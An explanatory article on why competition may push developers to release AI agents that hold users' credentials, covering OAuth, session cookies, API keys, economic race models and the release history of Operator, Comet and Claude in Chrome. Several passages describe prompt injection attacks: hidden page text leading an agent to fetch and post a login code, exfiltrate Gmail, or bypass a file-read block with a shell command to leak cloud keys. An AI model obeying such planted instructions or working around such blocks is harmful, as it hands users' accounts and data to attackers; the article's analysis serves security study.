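# Competitive pressure and the release of AI agents that hold user credentials

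## What does it mean for an AI agent to have a user's credentials?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it click, send, buy or run code, though the term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that "uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. Since late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and others have released agents that work inside a person's own accounts. These agents read the person's email, fill in forms on sites where the person has signed in, and make bookings. The companies compete for largely the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI warn on their products' help pages that an attacker may be able to hijack the agent.

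To act in a user's account, an agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a service that a request comes from an authorised user. Credentials include passwords, session cookies, and the tokens and keys that programs present to one another. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser after login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Delegated access means permission for an agent to act in a user's account, whether or not the model ever receives the password.

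A web page can contain hidden text that tells an agent to misuse the accounts a user is logged in to. In 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which an agent can read and act on pages where the user is logged in. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked the summarise button, Comet's assistant looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four techniques from a security audit of the same browser, each of which sent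 the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after a request for a summary.

### Ways into an account

The crudest way to let an agent in is to give it the password. The agent can then reach the whole account for as long as the password stays the same. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard meant to replace this habit, lists what goes wrong. The outside program has to store the password, the owner can't confine it to part of the account, and shutting out one program means changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. Anyone who breaks into the program gets the password and everything behind it. People who use agents share passwords anyway. An agent halts at a login page and waits, and according to Wang, in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, users often hand over the password to keep the job moving, which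 scatters copies through prompts and logs. (Wang is an executive at 1Password, a password manager company that sells a remedy.)

An agent in a browser that is already logged in to a site doesn't need to log in again, because the site treats any request that carries the session cookie as the user's own. An agent running in the user's everyday browser, as Comet's does, can therefore reach every account open there. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a Chrome extension that can also use an existing signed-in session. Other agents use a separate browser on the vendor's computers, where the user signs in to one site at a time. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a form that goes straight to the remote browser, the model doesn't see it, and OpenAI doesn't store it. The login persists for later tasks until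 the site expires it or the user clears that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. Notebookcheck points out that the session is then somewhere the user can't see, and stays there when the laptop is shut.

Access tokens came out of the effort to stop people sharing passwords. Under OAuth, an app that needs access to a user's calendar sends the user to the calendar company's own login page. A consent screen there lists the permissions the app is requesting. If the user agrees, the company issues the app a token, a string of characters that grants only those permissions. A token for Google's calendar service, for instance, doesn't open the same person's contacts. Access tokens have limited lifetimes, but the app can also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new ones. Watson's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025) notes that the OAuth standard sets no expiry date for refresh tokens,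 though many services have begun to issue shorter-lived ones. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists the usual reasons a Google refresh token stops working: the user revokes it, nobody uses it for six months, or it covers Gmail and the user changes the password. An agent that checks the inbox every morning will never reach the six-month limit, so a consent given once and forgotten can last a long time. A narrow token also doesn't help much in the email example, because the attacker needs only permission to read mail to get the code.

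Programmers often also have API keys, which are long strings that identify a customer to a service such as a cloud computing provider. Developers commonly keep their keys in a plain text file on their own machine, and a coding agent that can read the project folder can often read them too. With a key, the agent can do whatever the account allows, including running up bills. Many keys have no expiry date and work until someone cancels them with the provider, and Wang lists long-lived credentials among those that organisations find hard to revoke.

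A password manager can enter a user's credentials for an agent. In Anthropic's arrangement with 1Password, the agent requests a credential when it reaches a login page. The user sees which credential it requested and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password fills in the page. 1Password says that Claude, Anthropic's model, stops reading the site while this happens. The user can refuse any request, and access ends when the task does.

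Keeping the password away from the model protects the password but does much less to protect the account, because once the site accepts the login, the agent can use the account as it could in any logged-in browser. In the email example, the agent never learns the email password and doesn't need it. Exposing an inbox is especially risky because other services send their reset codes there, so whoever can read it can get into accounts that the user never connected to the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, warned of nearly the same attack, in which an agent looking for a restaurant encounters a malicious comment that directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. Browsers have rules that stop one site from reading another site's data, but those rules constrain the code on a page and don't stop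 an agent that moves from site to site with the user's own privileges.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The attack in the example is a prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker and not the user. Security writers call this form indirect, to distinguish it from a user typing hostile instructions straight into the system. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and the model predicts what should come next. The user's "Summarise this page" and the attacker's "open the inbox and find the code" are both in that sequence. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models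 can't reliably tell how much weight an instruction deserves from where it came from.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database separately, in a slot that the database never treats as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A model makes no distinction between data and instructions, David C writes, so it has no such slot. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, label a web page as untrusted, or scan it for suspicious text, but each of these methods tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. Bruce Schneier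 and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), point out that if developers put markers around untrusted text, attackers will write markers too.

That argument is about guarantees, so it still allows for large improvements. Developers have made attacks succeed much less often in their own tests, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the safety page for its browser extension, still tells users that the risk "is not zero".

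In computer security, a program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds has long been called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own write permission, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file.

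An agent summarising a hostile page is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The page's author has no right to the inbox, but the agent does, and the author's request reaches the inbox through the agent. Hardy's solution was to make a program present a specific permission with every request, so that the compiler's own licence could never apply to a file name supplied by a user. That works for a compiler, because its code fixes in advance which output belongs to whom. But an agent works out what to do from text that mixes the user's instructions with the attacker's, and it can present a valid permission for the attacker's purpose. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

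Willison identified three conditions that together allow this to become theft: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. In the email example, these are the inbox, the page, and the ability to post a reply. If any one were missing, the code would stay in the inbox. Ways to send data out are hard to notice. An agent that can load an image or open a link can put stolen text in the web address, and the attacker's server will record it. Email access alone meets all three conditions, since anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the account can send.

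API keys are just as easy to steal this way. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page disguised as a technical guide told the agent, in one-pixel type, to collect the user's cloud keys and include them in a web address. Antigravity's settings blocked the agent from opening the file that held the keys, so the agent used a system command to print the file's contents.

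Willison's condition covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still do damage if it can delete files or make purchases. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* quotes Anthropic listing deleted files and financial transactions among the possible results of a prompt injection.

Two other kinds of harm look similar to the user but have different causes. First, an agent can make a mistake without any attacker being involved. Asked to summarise the page and email the summary to a colleague, it might pick the wrong address. The Frontier Model Forum treats such accidents separately from attacks, although a confirmation prompt may catch either. Second, thieves can steal credentials from the vendor. A company whose agent reads mail through OAuth may keep refresh tokens on its servers, and an intruder who copies them can read the mail directly, within whatever permissions the tokens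 carry. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent this theft.

### Stages of release

Developers usually release an agent in stages. Staff use it first, followed by a limited group of users in a research preview labelled experimental, and then some or all paying subscribers. At general availability, the developer removes the experimental label. At each stage, the developer decides who gets the agent, which sites it may use, and which actions it must ask the user to confirm.

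Anthropic took a year to move Claude in Chrome from a pilot to general availability. It opened the pilot in August 2025, saying that internal testing "can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The pilot version could not visit financial sites, eWeek reported, and users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing or buying something. On 24 November 2025 the extension went to every subscriber on the expensive Max plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* for that day also list scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. The extension became generally available on 26 August 2026, according to the date on Anthropic's blog, which in practice means it is available on all paid plans. By late November 2026 it could visit financial sites with permission.

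OpenAI launched its cloud browser in July 2026 without support for logins. According to the version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* online at the time, the agent worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a login. OpenAI added logins within months, for the same paid plans. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits each new site. Users can turn this off entirely, though OpenAI advises against it, and the agent should still ask before it makes a payment or confirms a booking.

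These settings determine what the user in the email example would notice. Under the pilot rules for Claude in Chrome, posting the code in a public reply counted as publishing, so the user would have seen a prompt and could have refused. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a different default, in which the agent approves actions it judges safe. A second model, called a classifier, screens each step and blocks any that don't match the original request. Opening an inbox doesn't match a request for a summary, so the classifier should stop the attack there, but if it fails to, the user may see no prompt.

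## Why might competition lead a developer to release before the security is understood?

A developer that drops a confirmation prompt or opens an agent to more users makes its product more useful immediately. If an attacker later empties a user's inbox, that user may bear most of the loss. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an early paper on the economics of computer security, traces much insecurity to cases like this, where one party could prevent harm that another suffers.

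Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

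An agent's developer is in the same position as the British banks to the extent that users absorb the losses. Some of the people exposed aren't users, because an inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review commissioned by governments, notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

### The reward for being first

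Misplaced incentives could make a developer careless even without rivals, but Anderson attributes the hurry to how markets for information technology work. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy costs a lot to make and later copies cost very little, and switching products is expensive for customers. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early matters a great deal. Anderson calls Microsoft's attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets, though critics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

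Security can also discourage the people a new platform needs to attract. Anderson argues that Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with little security because mandatory controls would have made work harder for application programmers. Agent developers face a similar trade-off, since each site they block and each confirmation they require makes the agent less convenient.

Agents fit this account only in part. One person's agent doesn't get much better because a neighbour uses the same one, though websites may adapt to whichever agent is most popular. Each task also uses computing time, so an extra user isn't free. Switching costs are more plausible, because a user who changes agents has to set up logins and scheduled tasks again. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War*, an analysts' note on the launch of OpenAI's AI browser, Atlas, observes that Google's Chrome has kept its users in Europe even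 though the law there requires large platforms to prompt people to choose a default. If people are that slow to move, a developer has a strong motive to reach them before they settle on someone else's agent. (Chrome, on the other hand, was a late entrant itself.)

### Security that buyers can't see

A careful developer may struggle to recover the cost of a delay by charging more for a safer agent, because buyers can see whether an agent booked a flight but not how easily a stranger could hijack it. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows, with the example of used cars, that sellers of better goods have trouble getting a higher price when buyers can't judge quality.

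Anderson, who applies the idea to security products, illustrates it with used cars. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so buyers soon learn that every car on offer is bad, and the price drops to $1,000.

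With many grades of car, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's model, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both sides would gain from every sale. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with quality below 1. Those average 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again, so no price produces a sale.

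In "The Market for 'Lemons'", Akerlof argues that when buyers judge quality by the market average, the return on quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. If buyers judge AI agents this way, a developer that spends three months making its agent harder to hijack improves the reputation of all agents, including those of careless rivals, and so has less reason to delay release for that work.

The comparison is weak in one respect: Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, while a developer that hasn't finished its tests may know little more than its customers do. Akerlof's market still works when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, because they can trade at a price that reflects average quality. Even then, developers can't earn a premium for better security if no one has measured it.

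Akerlof lists several remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by going elsewhere. Licensing can certify minimum skill. Outside evaluation should also help, though Anderson found that how much it helps depends heavily on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor hires the evaluator and so has a reason to shop around for a lenient one.

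### Release now, repair later

A software maker, unlike a carmaker, can repair every copy at once. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a buggy product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people install it or a million, so the firm has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch after the market has grown.

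The 2006 version concludes that a software monopolist releases later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. The model counts the delay as a harm because customers go without a useful product. The 2003 version adds a competitor. In that model, the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and the firm spends more on patches, so they can be better off than under a monopoly.

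How well this applies to agents depends on how well their flaws can be repaired after release. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a developer can promise only to make attacks succeed less often, and a patch can't make an email private again once an attacker has read it. But many agents run partly or wholly on the developer's own computers, where a change can reach every user quickly. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends the model to software of this kind, for which the vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects. Despite this larger share, the vendor in the model releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them. Yet the number of defects left after patching may still be lower than the socially efficient number, so a buggy release doesn't prove that a firm has done too little.

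### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a larger danger, a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model also suits other technology races with a big prize for the winner. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

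A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e*, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the two are equal, which gives

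*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Information makes matters worse. When each of the original two teams knows both capabilities, the leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

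In a disaster, the winning team itself loses everything it hoped to gain. It still cuts corners because of what it would lose if a rival won. This is a reason to doubt that making developers pay for users' losses would be enough to slow them down.

The model has one prize, and only the winner's safety matters. In the market for agents, several firms sell at once and release new versions every few months, and a hijacked inbox doesn't put any of them out of business. This milder danger may prolong a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. They keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were paired and chose repeatedly between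 safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option, though they were playing a game and had no customers to lose.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm could improve an agent's security by delaying its release three months. The delay would cost the firm $60 million in profit. Of this, $50 million would go to a rival, and the other $10 million would be lost to everyone because a useful product arrives late. The delay would also cut users' expected losses from attacks by $40 million, of which the firm would have borne 20%, or $8 million.

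The firm releases because its $60 million gain exceeds its $8 million loss. For society, $50 million of that gain only changes hands, which leaves a $10 million gain against a $40 million loss, so waiting is better.

Economists call that $50 million business stealing, meaning profit that moves from one firm to a rival without any gain to users as a whole. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986), a study of how many firms enter a market, showed that a new firm counts the sales it takes from existing firms as a gain, although society gains little from the transfer. In one of its examples, three firms would be best, but seven enter. The paper also found that a new firm may offer variety that customers value at more than they pay for it, which can lead to too few firms entering. Likewise, a developer that releases a new kind of agent early could create more value than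 it collects.

In the example, the firm would still release early if it had to pay for all its users' losses, because it would lose $60 million by waiting and only $40 million by paying. If a rule made every firm wait, none would lose customers to a rival that released first, so each would lose only about $10 million. Whether the firms would welcome such a rule depends on how much of the harm they pay for.

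| Who waits | Share of user losses the firm bears | Cost of waiting to each firm ($ million) | Saving to each firm ($ million) | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 20% | 60 | 8 | Release |
| One firm alone | 100% | 60 | 40 | Release |
| All firms together | 20% | 10 | 8 | Release |
| All firms together | 100% | 10 | 40 | Wait |

Now suppose that a share *s* of users (not the safety level above) switch to a rival's equally risky agent instead of waiting for the delayed product, as the example has assumed so far. Attackers can still reach those users, so the delay saves only $40(1 − *s*) million. If 75% switch, the saving is $10 million, exactly what the delay costs society. If users moved in the same proportion as the profit, five in every six, the saving would be less than $7 million, and society would be better off if the firm released without delay. A developer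 who says that a rival would have launched anyway may have a point. That argument fails when all firms have to wait, because users then have no equally risky agent to switch to.

The $40 million is also the number a firm is least likely to know if it releases before finishing its security tests. When firms' estimates of it differ, the firm with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait, and its launch takes business from more cautious firms.

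### Could developers agree to wait?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat this as a collective action problem, in which all the firms would be better off if they all took care but each expects to gain by cutting corners. The three authors all worked at OpenAI at the time. In their account, a firm cooperates when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

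Here *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates. The firm gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect.

In the invented example, suppthe two firms each pay for all their users' losses, and the result when both release is set at zero. If both wait, each gains $30 million (40 − 10). A firm that waits alone loses $20 million (40 − 60), and a firm that releases while its rival waits takes $50 million from the rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 50*p* − 20 from waiting and 50*p* from releasing. Waiting is $20 million worse however much the firms trust each other, so a promise to wait wouldn't hold in a single round. An extra cost of more than $20 million for releasing early, whether from a fine or lost contracts, would make both firms wait. If the firms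 bore only 20% of the losses, that cost would have to exceed $52 million.

With other payoffs, whether firms cooperate can depend on whether they trust each other. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when firms gain more from it together, lose less by being cautious alone, and gain less by exploiting a cautious rival. Repetition also helps, because a firm that rushes a release this time can expect its rival to do the same next time. Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues say they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of failures.

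Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, contrary to their main assumption, because later entrants can use the pioneer's research and learn more about the market before committing. If so, the invented $50 million is too high and the pressure to rush is weaker.

### What pulls the other way

An unsafe product can damage a firm's reputation only if customers notice the failure and know whom to blame. Someone whose password reset code leaked through an agent may never learn how the thief got it. A widely publicized incident could bring strict regulation or frighten people away from agents altogether, but all developers would share that damage, so each has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole.

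Large business customers can ask suppliers for proof that their software is secure, as Patrick Opet, the head of information security at JPMorganChase, did in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025). He blamed "fierce competition" among software providers for rushed releases and demanded continuous evidence that security controls work, in place of the annual checks suppliers had relied on. One of his examples is an AI calendar tool that connects to company email through access tokens. He urged other customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something better. The letter gives no figures on how much competition matters, but it shows a buyer threatening to withhold business over security.

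*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI model have real influence over its provider. These businesses bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This differs from competition between developers for the same users, and the paper assumes that the businesses are all alike. A private subscriber can't negotiate with a provider as these businesses can.

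Even without a rival, developers also have a reason to release early, because they learn from real use. August and Niculescu (2013) describe this trade-off for ordinary software. Early release lowers initial quality but brings in error reports that make bugs cheaper to find. They quote Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, as saying in 2002 that error reporting helped the company remove more than half of all Office XP errors in one update. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its browser pilot.

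A developer can learn much about an agent's security from a small release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice, in which a laboratory has a model that can help both to attack and to defend computer systems. In the paper's analysis, giving the model to defenders first, for a limited time, was better for the defenders and the laboratory than releasing it to everyone or holding it back. The laboratory in the analysis has no rivals, so the result leaves out business stealing (taking customers from rivals).

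### What the record should show

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. For older software, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared vendors that shared the same flaw and found that competition affected how long they took to patch it. This finding does not show whether competition led vendors to release the software earlier.

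Nearly all of these accounts can explain an early release with known weaknesses, including the one in which a developer without rivals simply wants to learn, so release dates are more useful for telling the accounts apart. If business stealing drives the decision, developers should bring launches forward when a rival announces a similar product, and launches should cluster. The race model predicts the most risk when the leaders are close, and more caution from a firm with a long lead. If a developer kept to its schedule whatever its rivals did, that would be evidence against both explanations.

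If Anderson is right about misplaced incentives, developers should protect most carefully against losses they would have to pay for themselves, and rely on warnings where the user would pay. This should hold even for a developer with no close competitor. If the lemons account is right, developers will advertise speed and convenience, and a safer agent will earn its developer little extra money until buyers can compare security results.

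*Sell First, Fix Later* implies that developers spend heavily on repairs after launch, and spend more as the number of users grows. If serious weaknesses in a popular product went unfixed for months, that would be evidence against the paper's account. A developer that releases mainly to learn should start with a small group and admit more people as its measurements improve. Opening the agent to millions of subscribers before then would teach the developer little more, but could bring in a lot of business.

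If developers want to wait but would fall behind by waiting alone, they are likely to support common rules and to hold back when their rivals do. If business customers have the influence Opet hopes for, the versions sold to companies are likely to have stricter default settings than those sold to individuals.

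## How did developers decide when to release these agents?

Developers publish launch dates, terms of access and warnings, but rarely the discussions behind them. OpenAI's first agent is a partial exception. It came out three months after Anthropic's, and reporters citing anonymous sources attributed the wait to prompt injection.

### Anthropic releases, OpenAI waits

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It was a public beta for developers, who could build it into their own software but had to supply the machine. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, recalls that this meant running a Docker container, an isolated environment, on one's own hardware. The accounts Claude could reach therefore depended on the setup, from none in an empty container to every account left logged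 in on a laptop's browser.

Anthropic warned of the danger that day, in what Willison called a big red "Caution" box. According to Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. The company advised developers to use a dedicated virtual machine with minimal privileges, allow only approved sites, have a person confirm consequential actions, and avoid giving Claude login information. An agent set up that way has few credentials to misuse, but without a login it also can't answer the user's email.

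Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explained why the company released computer use when it did. Anthropic sorts its models into levels of catastrophic risk, and this version of Claude needed no safeguards beyond those already in place. The company thought it better to add computer use then, and start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high", than to introduce it in a more dangerous model. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* described the company as defending its decision to release the tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it.

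That reasoning applies better to catastrophic risks than to stolen logins. At the time, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score 70–75%. The next-best model scored 7.7%. An agent with so little skill is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it could leak a reset code just by opening an inbox and copying six digits. However, few people would give their passwords to an agent that fails so often.

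Other companies were preparing their own agents. Google was working on Project Jarvis, a Chrome-based assistant for shopping and booking travel, and planned to launch it that December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024). Microsoft had added automation features to its Copilot assistant. In November, Bloomberg reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI executives had told staff to expect an agent called Operator in January.

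On 7 January 2025, the technology news site *The Information* reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator's release. Landymore summarizes the report in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. An OpenAI employee told the site that agents face more attacks than chatbots because they browse the web, and that they can do far more damage once an attacker controls them. Other employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but mostly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

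This account comes entirely from anonymous staff, and it is unclear how long the delay was. In mid-November, Bloomberg's sources said the launch was planned for January, and OpenAI kept to that date. So the worry about prompt injection had either already shaped the plan by then or pushed the launch back from an earlier, unpublished date. In its own documents, OpenAI explained why the first release was small but not why it came in January.

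Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar criticism under his own name in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic had released a computer-using agent "without any safety mitigations", and that he could only imagine the reaction if OpenAI had done the same (Barlow, *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon*). In The Decoder's version, he wrote that OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate".

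Zaremba worked for a competitor, and he overstated the case. Anthropic had built classifiers to detect misuse, and it limited Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media. But those measures dealt mainly with users who meant harm. Developers got little more than a warning and a list of precautions to protect against hostile web pages. Zaremba's remark also suggests that OpenAI expected to face more public anger than Anthropic would for the same mistake. That would have given OpenAI a reason to be careful regardless of the danger to users.

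### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The day before, Google had announced that Gemini on phones could carry out tasks across several apps (Platformer, *OpenAI launches its agent*). Perplexity launched an Android assistant on the same day as Operator. The company said the assistant could help people buy things, but a reviewer cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) found that feature slow and prone to errors.

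Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers that started with none of the user's logins, so users had to log in to any account it needed during the task. Platformer's reviewer found this maddening. Getting the price of an Uber took five minutes because the reviewer had to give Operator an email address, a phone number and then a code Uber had texted. Having to log in each time also protected users, since a hijacked agent could reach only the accounts they had logged in to during that session. Willison advised starting a fresh session for every task so that old logins wouldn't accumulate.

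According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's safety, security and product staff first attacked a version of Operator with no safeguards before its release. OpenAI then added safeguards and gave access to outside testers in twenty countries. The testers sometimes built mock websites and emails to avoid doing real harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that their results might miss the worst cases. It gave this as a reason to begin with a limited group of users and watch them closely.

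The finished product asked for confirmation before it sent an email or bought something. It refused banking transactions, and on email sites it paused if the user looked away. A second model monitored the screen for injected instructions and could stop the task. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with every known case of prompt injection, but that such attacks "remain an area of concern".

Users noticed Operator's caution. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper on cooperation between AI developers described earlier, shared a screenshot in which Operator had stopped on a meme-making website because the monitor flagged the user's caption, "I can assist with any user request", as a possible attack.

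The day before the launch, The Decoder relayed a report from *The Information* that Operator would work on sites that need a login, except Gmail. But several examples in OpenAI's system card show Operator working in a Gmail inbox. *The Information* had the launch week right, so its sources knew something about the release, but the Gmail discrepancy is a reason to treat their account of the delay with some caution.

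On 11 March 2025 OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to selected developers. It warned them that a prompt injection could do more damage than in Operator, because the model might be controlling the developer's own operating system. It recommended isolated environments and human oversight. Anthropic had given much the same advice five months earlier, and Zaremba had treated that advice as no protection. OpenAI also supplied Operator's checks for injected instructions with the model and limited access to some developers.

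### Five releases in fifteen weeks

Between 9 July and 21 October 2025, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic released three new browser agents and one general-purpose agent, and Perplexity opened its browser to everyone. Rivalry could have produced this cluster of releases, but so could technical progress. Models were improving quickly at every company. OpenAI's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld in January, three months after Anthropic's set a record of 14.9%. Products that depend on the same ability may well become possible at about the same time.

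Perplexity was first, releasing its Comet browser on 9 July to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, after testing it with some Windows users in June. Comet's assistant could send an email or buy a product from a sidebar, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. Unlike Operator, Comet didn't require users to log in separately for the agent, because the agent worked in the browser they were already using. An employee who used Comet at work could therefore give the agent access to company systems and internal portals. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* identified this risk for the university's own staff.

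Websites had little chance of treating Comet differently from its user. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, records that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. It also cites outside reports that Comet identifies itself to sites exactly as Chrome does.

Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October, twelve weeks after launch. The company told PPC Land that millions of people had joined the waiting list by then (*Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*). Brave had already published its Comet attack, which used a Reddit comment to steal a login code.

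OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers in July. Its developers combined Operator with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources. They explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the agent had a virtual computer with two kinds of browser, a command line and connections to other services, and could work for up to an hour. OpenAI discussed prompt injection in a system card the same month, and warned on the product's help page of an attack on a user's Gmail much like Brave's.

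The Information reports, citing one person with knowledge of the product, that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying users a week around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. The peak was about 11% of paying users but less than 1% of all weekly ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had hoped to reach 10% of all weekly users. The company also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The same person said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. If those figures are right, OpenAI gained less from releasing early than it had expected.

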